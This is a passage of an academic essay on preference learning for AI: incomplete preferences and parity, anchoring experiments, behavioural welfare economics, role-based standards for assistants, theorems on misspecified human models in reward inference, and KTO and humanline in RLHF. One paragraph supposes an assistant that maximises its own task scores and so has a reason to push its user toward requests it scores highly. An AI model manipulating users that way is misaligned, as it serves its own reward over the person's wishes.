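The small-improvement argument is meant to show that two such options are not equally good. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, presents it with a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay makes the law career better than it was. If the original law career were exactly as good as the philosophy career, the improved one would have to be better than the philosophy career too.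 But $1,000 hardly seems enough to settle the choice, so the two original careers weren't equally good.

Chang uses a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person just can't tell. Someone tastes both and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the same tea tastes better than the first, but still no better than the coffee. The person has nothing left to find out, and nobody else has more authority on what tastes better to them.

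This is convincing for drinks but less so for careers, since nobody can sample both lives. For harder cases, Chang imagines a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and a sceptic would have to explain why careful people so regularly make this mistake. That makes the sceptic's view somewhat harder to defend, though the committee may still just not know which philosopher has shown more talent.

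Chang thinks that the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and that they are not equally creative either. Now imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless amateur. Mozart is clearly more creative than the amateur, and one tiny change shouldn't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Other philosophers think that such cases are vague, like the question of whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The disagreement matters less to a developer, because on either view a single number for each option misdescribes the person's preferences.

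### What a single utility function adds

Suppose the function assigns philosophy a value of 70. If it also assigns law 70, it ranks law with the extra $1,000 above philosophy. If it assigns law slightly less, it ranks philosophy above law. Whatever the values, the function ranks at least one pair that the person left unranked.

A system that learns from choices will rank options that the person does not rank, and will give no warning that it has done so. Suppose that a person choosing between law and philosophy in effect tosses a coin, whether or not the law career pays an extra $1,000, but takes the better-paid law career over the original one 99 times in 100. If the system uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and learns from equal numbers of each of the three comparisons, the best-fitting values are about −0.74 for law, 0 for philosophy and 0.74 for better-paid law. It therefore predicts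 that the person will choose better-paid law over philosophy 68% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. More data of the same kind would only make the system more confident in these values. An assistant that maximised them would steer the person into law if a firm offered the extra $1,000, and back to philosophy if the firm withdrew it.

The formal alternative to a single utility function is a set of them. One option beats another only if every function in the set gives it a higher value. The table shows an example with two functions and invented values.

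| Option | Function that stresses money | Function that stresses independence |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 70 | 50 |
| Law plus $1,000 | 71 | 51 |
| Philosophy | 60 | 65 |
| A tedious, badly paid job | 20 | 10 |

Better-paid law ranks above law, and every other option ranks above the tedious job. Neither version of law ranks above or below philosophy, which matches the pattern in Chang's example. Thoma (2026) notes in *The precision fallacy* that some philosophers who represent a person's beliefs by a family of probability functions extend the method to families of utility functions. A system can get a similar result in other ways, for example by giving each option a range of values or keeping a separate score for each thing the person cares about.

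Describing a person with a set of functions is different from being uncertain about which function is correct, though the two are easily confused. A robot in an assistance game that considers the two functions equally likely would average them, giving 61 for better-paid law and 62.5 for philosophy, and recommend philosophy. If it gave the money function a probability of 60%, the averages would be 63 and 62, and it would recommend law. Averaging always produces a ranking. It also assumes that one function is right and that a good enough question could reveal which. If the person's preferences are incomplete, both functions describe the person, and no honest answer would eliminate either.

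The drawback is that the system often has no recommendation. If ten functions ranked two options independently, they would all agree only about once in 500 pairs. Real functions for one person would agree far more often, since they would all rate health above illness. But a careful developer who includes every reasonable way of weighing money against independence may still end up with a system that seldom gives advice. It can still discard the beaten options and leave the person to choose between better-paid law and philosophy. That suits a careers adviser, but a self-driving car has to do something within the next second, so its developer must add a rule for undecided cases, and that rule will reflect the developer's own judgement.

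### The money pump

Many economists and AI researchers think that a rational agent must have complete preferences, because others can exploit incomplete ones through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose someone has the better-paid law career. They don't rank it above philosophy, so they have no reason to refuse a swap for philosophy. They don't rank philosophy above ordinary law either, so they accept a second swap and end up with the career they started with, minus $1,000.

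Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on a reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The person can make it a rule never to accept an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up better-paid law, they would refuse ordinary law and stay in philosophy. A formal version of this rule protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps, so the argument doesn't show that they must complete their preferences. But the rule makes the person's choices harder for an observer to interpret, because whether they accept ordinary law now depends on what they gave up earlier, which the observer may not have seen.

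Thoma has a reply that works even if the money-pump argument succeeds. You might be choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large one with tacky fixtures and a long commute but countryside nearby. After an annoying commute you want the small one, and after seeing pictures of nature you want the large one. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that a rational person would settle on a ranking and stick to it. But if your wishes don't determine how much commuting the countryside is worth, several rankings are equally permissible, and until you adopt one there is no fact about which is yours. So even if the risk of being money-pumped gives you a reason to adopt a ranking, it doesn't give a machine a reason to choose one for you.

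### Values formed when the question is asked

Armstrong and Mindermann treated anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on people's judgments, as a bias. Experiments on anchoring also raise the possibility that people had no value in mind to distort. For their 2003 paper *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The researchers actually sold some of the products based on these answers.

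Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They knew which product they preferred, but apparently not what it was worth to them. (Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.)

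The students may have lacked information about the products, so Ariely and colleagues next tested an unpleasant noise, which people could hear before pricing it. In one experiment, 132 people heard a 30-second scream. One group then said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, another said whether they would for 50 cents, and a control group got no such question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. The groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds. Yet prices rose sensibly with the length of the noise, averaging 28 cents for ten seconds, 49 for thirty and 66 for a minute. An observer who saw only the choices made after the opening question would find them orderly and could easily fit a utility function to them.

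Market competition didn't remove the effect of the opening question. When groups of six to eight people bid against each other to hear the noise, the bids within each group converged, but towards the level suggested by the opening number. Winners earned an average of 59 cents per noise in the groups with a high opening number and 8 cents in the groups with a low one.

People's prices also depend on things that no experimenter could leave out, such as the order in which they price the noises. In a version with longer noises, people who priced the ten-minute noise first asked for $5.16, while people who had already priced two shorter noises asked for $7.15. For the shortest noise, the average was $3.78 when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. A defender of bias models could propose subtracting the effect of the anchor, since the 44 cents that the control group asked for might be the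 true price. The system can't subtract the effect of order in the same way, because somebody has to choose an order and neither is more neutral than the other.

In the same experiment, the participants ranked the noise against other annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their social security numbers had shifted the prices they gave but did not affect this ranking. The evidence as a whole suggests that people have many stable rankings but few stable judgments of how much things are worth. A system can therefore be fairly confident that someone prefers the keyboard to the trackball, but much less confident about how many minutes of noise the keyboard is worth to them. A utility function requires such amounts whenever it trades one good against another. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which people who had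 sampled an experience sometimes had no settled sense of even whether it was good or bad.

### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists faced this problem before AI researchers did. They usually treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them, which is essentially what a bias model does. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes that each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. In their view, nobody has given evidence that such an agent exists or explained how its mind would work.

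An experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the difficulty. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. To find Joe's real preference, they invent SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much enjoyment the cake would give and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but neither this knowledge nor any known principle of reasoning tells him how to weigh enjoyment against health. If his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he makes no error by following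 his inclination and taking whatever is at the front. Removing all of Joe's mistakes may therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

This is a strong argument against assuming that correction always leads to a single answer, but it doesn't show that correction never does. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pick an expensive energy tariff for the same energy are making a mistake, because everyone involved would rather pay less. They also allow that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having a far-sighted system and an impulsive one. The smoker is close to that case, so their criticism does little to weaken the best example for bias models.

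Beck (2023) offers one defence in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, arguing that economists can drop the inner agent and still correct people's preferences if they understand rationality as consistency among a person's attitudes rather than as faultless reasoning. This answers the psychological objection, but Thoma's point about the flats still applies because several consistent rankings may fit the same person.

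Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give up the search for hidden preferences. Under their criterion, x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. This leaves Joe's cake and fruit unranked. If one person showed both of the mug valuations, the mug would rank above $3 and below $8, but would be unranked against any amount between $3.12 and $7.12. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) defends the approach, arguing that it respects choice directly and needs no unverifiable assumptions about underlying objectives.

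This criterion gives no verdict on the smoker who abstains one time in ten, which is better than the wrong answer that the Boltzmann formula gives with high confidence. But it would imply that someone who smokes at every opportunity prefers to smoke, however much they wished to stop. Thoma explains that the framework lets an analyst set aside clearly mistaken choices, such as those based on a false belief. Setting aside choices made under temptation as well requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described. Thoma also warns that people who fill the gaps tend to use their own values. For example, writers on consumer policy often assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier option.

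### Standards for a role

In 2016, Sotala criticised the standard concept of preference for treating preferences as units with no internal structure. A single ranking cannot represent an addict's wish not to want the drug. In a test called "Less Is More", three-year-olds choose between a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the tray they don't point at. They often point at the tray with five even though they understand the rule. A good bias model could handle that case by treating the pointing as a failure of self-control.

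Sotala's example from property law is harder to handle. American law traditionally gave landowners the space above their land to an indefinite height, which would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because owners lost little they had cared about. A system that modeled only landowners' preference for owning the sky above them couldn't have predicted this without also modeling the reasons for that preference.

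Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build this idea into a three-stage model of choice. A person evaluates the options by each relevant standard, such as cost, comfort or honesty, then weighs the standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and finally acts on the result. The weighing may leave some options unranked. People can usually weigh all the standards when choosing groceries or travel plans, so a single reward function is a fair summary in those cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a single reward function for a general assistant that works across many areas of a person's life.

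They propose that such a system should follow standards suited to its social role. People already judge a doctor or a tutor by what a good doctor or tutor does, without first computing a utility function for each patient or pupil. On this account, a good assistant admits that it doesn't know everything about what a person values. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person understand them and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It may put a person's considered values above an immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards.

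The proposal resembles current practice in RLHF, where raters usually say which of two answers is more helpful or truthful and seldom say what they want for their own lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these choices are evidence about a standard for assistants. But a reward model trained on them still gives every answer a single number, so changing the target doesn't by itself allow options to go unranked.

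Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also sometimes leave gaps in the machine's own preferences. Suppose an assistant scores 9 for writing a birthday message and 5 for helping with a tax return, and tries to maximise its total. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for birthday messages. An assistant that ranked answers to the same request, but didn't rank the requests themselves, would have no such reason. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

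The main weakness of role standards is that they still require a bias model. An assistant that respects a person's considered values has to find out what those are. To help the smoker, it needs a bias model to distinguish a hard choice, which it should leave alone, from a temptation that the smoker would like help to resist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and suggest that models of how people think with limited time and attention could give an assistant its understanding of the user. The assistant's role would then determine how it acts on that understanding.

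The standards can also conflict. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, observes that nurses may emphasise holistic care and patient advocacy while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis and treatment, so a system for hospitals can't simply average the two. Li thinks affected communities should help set the standards, but warns that the results may depend on how well organised each community is.

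### Idealised preferences and narrow tasks

Defenders of preferences can reply that gaps in people's current preferences don't matter, because an AI system should follow the preferences people would have after learning more and thinking harder. The most ambitious version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues group it with theories that would align AI with what a person or humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection.

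Reflection would certainly close some gaps. Someone who can't choose between law and philosophy may never have met a corporate lawyer, and a month in a law firm could settle it. But SuperReasoner already has all the relevant information and still can't rank the cake and the fruit. If people can complete their preferences in several reasonable ways, the outcome may depend on which considerations they meet first, much as the prices for noise depended on which noise came first. The developer would then have to choose a starting point or accept an idealised ranking with gaps in it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more practical complaint that it is far from clear how anyone would put such an abstract principle into operation. (Preferences that genuinely change during the process raise a further problem.)

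A more modest reply is that most systems need only part of a ranking. A robot carrying coffee has to take into account that its owner doesn't want coffee on the laptop, but it doesn't matter whether the owner can rank law against philosophy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree with this, so the disagreement is about how broad a system's job is. A bias model could be adequate for energy tariffs, while the same method applied to a person's whole life could produce a largely fictional utility function.

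### What evidence would count

Inconsistent choices alone can't show that people's preferences are incomplete, because random error and ignorance also produce them. Li cites a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. The study is a good reason to take gaps in people's preferences seriously, but it doesn't show how many would remain after further thought.

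A better experiment would influence people in different directions before a hard choice, for example by having half consider a high salary first and half a low one. It would then give them weeks to think, with facts and a trial of each option. If both groups later ranked the options the same way, and an extra $1,000 began to decide close choices, people probably had an underlying ranking that the first salary had obscured. If the groups still ranked the options differently and each was content with its own ranking, there was probably no single underlying ranking. Researchers could also offer to sell more information to people who still can't decide. People who think there is an answer have more reason to buy it than people who understand both options and find them on a par.

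Developers could run an easier test by having an assistant ask similar users the same questions in different orders, infer each user's utility function, and give advice about important decisions. If the advice hardly varied with the order of the questions, incomplete preferences would be a minor problem in practice. If the assistant recommended different careers to people with the same circumstances and stated values because of which question came first, it would be creating the preferences it was supposed to learn.

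## How much harm an inaccurate bias model does

No bias model of a person will ever be exact, so developers who use such models need to know whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the preferences a system infers. Researchers have proved that it does under some assumptions and that it can lead to a large one under others. These assumptions differ mainly in which preferences and which model errors they allow.

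Steinhardt and Evans warned early on that the model with the best predictions may still get a person's values wrong. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it wrongly predicts two days off along the way, it scores only 98%. The problem is worse for longer plans. If the goal comes on day 1,000, two such mistakes in the whole period still make the model that includes the goal less accurate than the one that omits it.

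A defender of the method could reply that the details of the work would reveal the goal, since a student preparing for an exam might skip chapters that someone reading for pleasure would enjoy. Steinhardt and Evans thought this reasonable, but pointed out that language models built on grammar had predicted text less well than simpler models that ignored it. They suggested focusing on the predictions most closely tied to values, such as what the person does on day 100. That should help, but it requires someone to decide which predictions those are.

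They also considered someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a system that assumed random error assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. A system that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability.

### A tiny error in the worst place

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied systems that pick the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They measured a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of a choice's true probability to the model's probability, averaged over the choices the person makes. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If someone smokes on 90% of occasions and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.04.

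Their first theorem is bad news. It covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small, they can construct a person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The error is at least half the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. (The paper puts it at more than half the largest squared distance, which is impossible when the inferred value lies in the middle of the range. The proof supports the weaker figure.)

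In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 0 means the person likes low numbers, and a θ near 1 means they like high ones. The system observes the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but this person wildly overrates an extremely narrow band of numbers around 1, the choice the system happened to observe. The band is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly departs from the Boltzmann formula.

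Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. They are surely right about the construction itself, because it requires the person's bias to affect exactly the actions that were observed, as though someone had designed the bias after seeing the data.

### When the harm stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives a guarantee under one main condition:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

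The average covers only the situations the person encounters. The number c comes from the condition that both the person's behaviour and the model are "strongly log-concave" in the reward parameters. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least c. It can therefore have only one peak, so once an action starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, making chocolate more rewarding will never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

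To apply the guarantee to the smoker, suppose the person prefers abstaining by 1 unit, β is 1, and temptation adds a pull of only 0.1 units toward smoking, which the model leaves out. The system then infers that abstaining is better by 0.9 units, and the divergence is about 0.001. If the true difference could be anything from −3 to 3, c is about 0.041, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.05, compared with an actual squared error of 0.01.

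With the pull of 3.2 units from the original example, the system infers that smoking is better by 2.2 units. The squared error is now about 10. The theorem's limit is about 880, but no squared error within the range can exceed 36, so the guarantee holds without ruling out any possible error. The limit is this high because the model was badly wrong to begin with. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that treating biased people as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour.

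A developer who includes temptation but misjudges its strength has some room for error. The system estimates how much better smoking is than abstaining by subtracting the assumed pull from 2.2. At the true pull of 3.2, it gets the right answer, −1. At 2.5 it gets −0.3, which is too weak but still favours abstaining. It concludes that the person wants to smoke only if the assumed pull is below 2.2, so the developer can underestimate the pull by almost a third. The margin would be much smaller for someone who preferred abstaining by only 0.1 units.

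The condition can fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. This could happen if the upper route leads to two prizes, one worth θ and one worth 10 − θ, while another route leads to a prize worth 6. Someone who goes up might have a θ of 1 or 9, and a slight error in the model could change the system's estimate from one to the other. The same problem arises when an observer sees someone turn into a street with both a gym and a pub and tries to infer what they want. Hong and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on the guarantee where the condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

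They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases. For short-sightedness, the limit is proportional to the gap between the true and assumed discount factors, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the multiplier is 500, which makes the limit useless as a guarantee. The case for optimism therefore depends heavily on experiments.

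### Simulated people and ten real ones

Hong and colleagues began with three gridworlds of 8 × 4 squares. The system had to infer the value of a distant goal from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. A nearer stopping point was worth 1, lava trapped anyone who touched it, and 30% of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of going astray and set off for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping point. The system assumed that people had neither bias. In all three worlds, the error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

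They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations, choosing among 32 candidates. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or hadn't finished learning to fly.

For the human test, ten people played a simplified version of the game, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually blended in more of the imitated human behaviour. As the blend came closer to the human pilots, the error in the inferred position fell, and a small error in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

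This evidence is useful partly because the game fixed the players' goal, so the researchers knew the right answer. But it is an easy case, because only one number was unknown and blending in the correct answer improves a model more smoothly than research on human biases is likely to. The test also pooled data from ten people to imitate a single pilot, so it can't show how well the system would work with an unusual individual.

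### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which wrong assumptions still lead to the right answer with unlimited data. They counted an inferred reward function as right if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

A wrong β passes even the strict test, as long as the person follows the Boltzmann formula. It changes the estimated size of the person's preferences but not their order. The Boltzmann model also finds the best policies for someone who departs from the formula, as long as the action they take most often in every situation is still the best one. The smoker doesn't meet this condition, because they take the worse action nine times in ten. A system that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to such departures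 from its assumption. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about where actions lead.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward function. They used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 when the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 for almost any two functions picked at random. If the assumed discount factor differs from the person's at all, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

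To see why, suppose people can stay at home, which is worth 0, or go out, which affects them that evening and the next day. Their daily discount factor is 0.90, but the system assumes 0.91. One person gains 1 from the evening and feels nothing the next day. Another gains 181 and then loses 200 to a hangover, so going out is worth 181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1 when they decide. Going out is worth the same to both, so they go out equally often. But at the system's discount factor, the second person's evening is worth 181 − 0.91 × 200 = −1, so the system should encourage the first person to go out and discourage the second, and it can't tell them apart. If the system assumed 0.901, the second person would have to lose more than 1,000 to the hangover for this to happen. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it allows such a person however small the system's error is.

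A wrong assumption about where actions lead has similar effects. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a walker on ice who tries to go right lands to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. One walker gets 1 for each of these outcomes. A second loses 1 for landing directly to the right but gets 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. For going left, both walkers' rewards have the opposite signs. The two behave identically on ice, but on dry ground, where every step goes straight, the first would go right and the second would go left.

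Skalse and Abate also prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, someone who very slightly prefers smoking behaves almost identically to someone who very slightly prefers abstaining. Confusing the two preferences can be harmful, because a person who seems to choose at random may care a great deal about the outcome but choose carelessly.

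### Misjudging the options a person had

A system can correctly model how people choose and still be wrong about which options they were choosing between. Steinhardt and Evans note that if a system wrongly assumes someone has an ability, it may conclude that they strongly prefer not to use it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and never notices that the shop sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

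Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in four simulated worlds of 20 × 20 squares, with 24 trials of each kind. A simulated person demonstrated a route past lava, and a robot inferred the person's reward from that route. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Robot's list of options, compared with the person's | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
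|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The first two figures cancel because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, as long as the person would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both errors are equally likely.

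The largest regret in the last row was 24.7. This kind of error can make the robot infer the opposite of the truth. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that the person liked lava and long journeys. A more realistic bias, considering only routes that end at the goal because people often take "goal" to mean the end, led to a regret of 0.666 in simulation.

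Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. But in the peanuts example, the robot's list was too long, and the robot still got the preference backwards because the shopper had noticed only one packet, which was the worst on the list.

### Why more data does not remove the error

More demonstrations reduce the uncertainty that comes from having seen only a few choices, but they don't correct a mistake that affects every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a system that chooses where to watch a person next, so that it learns a reward that also works in new surroundings. In tests with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time worked as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did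 with 100.

Villin and colleagues then consider a demonstrator who, unlike the earlier ones, is slightly mistaken about the task's objective and so acts on a reward function close to the true one. Up to constant factors, the system's loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is what the person loses by acting on the mistaken objective, and "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias". Well-chosen mazes don't remove it either, since the person makes the same mistake in all of them. A bias that most raters of a language model share would persist for the same reason.

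The same analysis covers a wrong β. The extra loss is at most the square of the relative error times a constant that depends on the task, so a 10% error adds at most 0.01 times the constant and a 50% error adds at most 0.25 times. Skalse and Abate found a wrong β harmless because they looked only at the ranking of policies. Villin and colleagues also take into account how random the system's own behaviour should be, which depends on the size of the rewards.

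The result is fairly reassuring about people who are nearly right, because the system does about as well as the person. But a bias model is supposed to help a system do better than the person. The mistake is also large in the smoker's case, where the behaviour fits a reward that differs from the true one by 3.2 units and has the opposite sign.

### Which assumptions fit real people

The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues limit the size of rewards, assume exactly one reward fits the data best, and average over the data the person might produce. Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size and require a guarantee for every possible person. They object that in most real cases many rewards fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave their main condition largely unexamined. They also reject the squared distance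 between rewards as a measure of error. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any decisions, while the distance between a slight liking for smoking and a slight dislike of it is small even though the preferences are opposite.

In the example of the evening out, the error in the inferred value equals the gap between the discount factors times the size of the next day's effect. If the size of a hangover's effect is never more than 10, a gap of 0.01 changes the value of the evening by at most 0.1, so a small error in the model causes only a small error in the value. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards in a way like this could avoid their negative results, but the developer would have to be sure that the person's true reward is within the limits.

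The harm from an inaccurate bias model therefore depends largely on how often people face decisions with large effects that nearly cancel. Landing a spacecraft or driving to work probably involves few of these. Taking out a loan, drinking heavily for a night and smoking a cigarette each bring a benefit now and a considerable drawback later, and these are the decisions for which people most need a bias model. The optimistic result is probably less reliable for them than for decisions like those involved in driving to work.

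An experiment could test this. Researchers would pay participants for their choices in a task with several payoffs. Some payoffs would arrive days later and partly offset earlier ones, and some options would be easy to overlook. The researchers would then fit a range of bias models, from the Boltzmann formula to much more detailed ones, and measure each model's divergence on choices not used to fit it. A system would use each model to infer the payoffs from behaviour alone, then choose for the participants in a changed version of the task. The researchers would record how much money the system's choices cost the participants.

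If the losses fell steadily as the divergence fell, better models of human behaviour would reliably produce better inferences, as Hong and colleagues hope. If models with almost the same small divergence led to very different losses, and some led to the worst option, Skalse and Abate's worst cases would be a practical problem. The researchers could also check Hong and colleagues' condition directly by raising one payoff in small steps and counting how often people take each action. If some action became rarer and then more common again, the condition would fail for that task.

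Researchers can assign payoffs in an experiment but can't assign cravings, so they need a separate test for temptation. They could recruit smokers who have each paid a deposit that they lose if they smoke, and check whether models fitted only to their earlier smoking can infer that they want to quit. Treating the deposit as evidence of what these people really want is a normative assumption, but most of them would probably agree with it.

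## Bias models in the training of language models

Developers who use RLHF already assume a model of human error, usually the Boltzmann formula with the same β for every rater and every question. If β is 1 and three raters in four prefer one answer, the reward model learns to score that answer about 1.1 higher than the other, whether those three were right or were misled by the same trick question. Some researchers have responded by deliberately building human biases into the training objective, because models seem to learn better that way. Others try to stop the raters' biases from reaching the model.

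### Imitating human biases: KTO and humanline

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. In the 1992 version, a typical person values a gain of z dollars at z^0.88 and a loss of z dollars at −2.25 × z^0.88. Winning $100 is then worth 58 and losing $100 is worth −129, so a fair coin toss between the two is worth about −36 and the person turns it down.

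*KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), adapted this curve for training language models. The method needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer, while most methods need comparisons between answers. Instead of dollars, it measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was under an earlier copy of the model. The reference point is the average of this change across the model's own answers. The curve flattens at both ends, so an answer has little further effect once the model has learned it, and a "good" answer has little effect if the model gives it an extremely low probability.

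In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO generally did as well as or better than direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. One model solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When the researchers replaced KTO's curve with a straight line, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

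KTO imitates human bias but doesn't correct for it, because it takes raters' labels as given instead of estimating what they would have said without the bias. The imitation is also loose, since the default settings leave out loss aversion. Training usually worked best when good answers had between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is if anything the reverse of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think that people almost certainly judge text differently from money.

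Part of the benefit probably comes from the flat ends of the curve, which make training ignore labels that look like mistakes. Ignoring those labels doesn't help with a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, KTO in its default form makes the majority's choice relatively more likely.

KTO also leaves out prospect theory's account of probability, in which people give too much weight to extreme outcomes. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) give the example of a gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 0.2 and $50 with a probability of 0.6. A person might treat these probabilities as 0.3 and 0.5. They suggest that people have a similarly distorted sense of what a language model is likely to write. Common reinforcement learning algorithms already use clipping, which limits how much one update can change a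 model, and they prove that clipping is a special case of this distortion. Their method adds another round of clipping and regularly updates the older copy of the model that training uses for comparison.

Language models usually perform better if they write new answers throughout training than if they learn from a fixed set, but writing new answers is slow. On instruction-following tasks, models trained on new answers beat a strong rival model 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as those trained on fixed data. Humanline closed that gap using fixed data, and one version trained more than six times faster. In mathematics, a model could generate new answers 64 times less often and still solve 59.3% of the test problems. In Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh notes that GLM-5, a Chinese coding model, combined humanline with conventional training.

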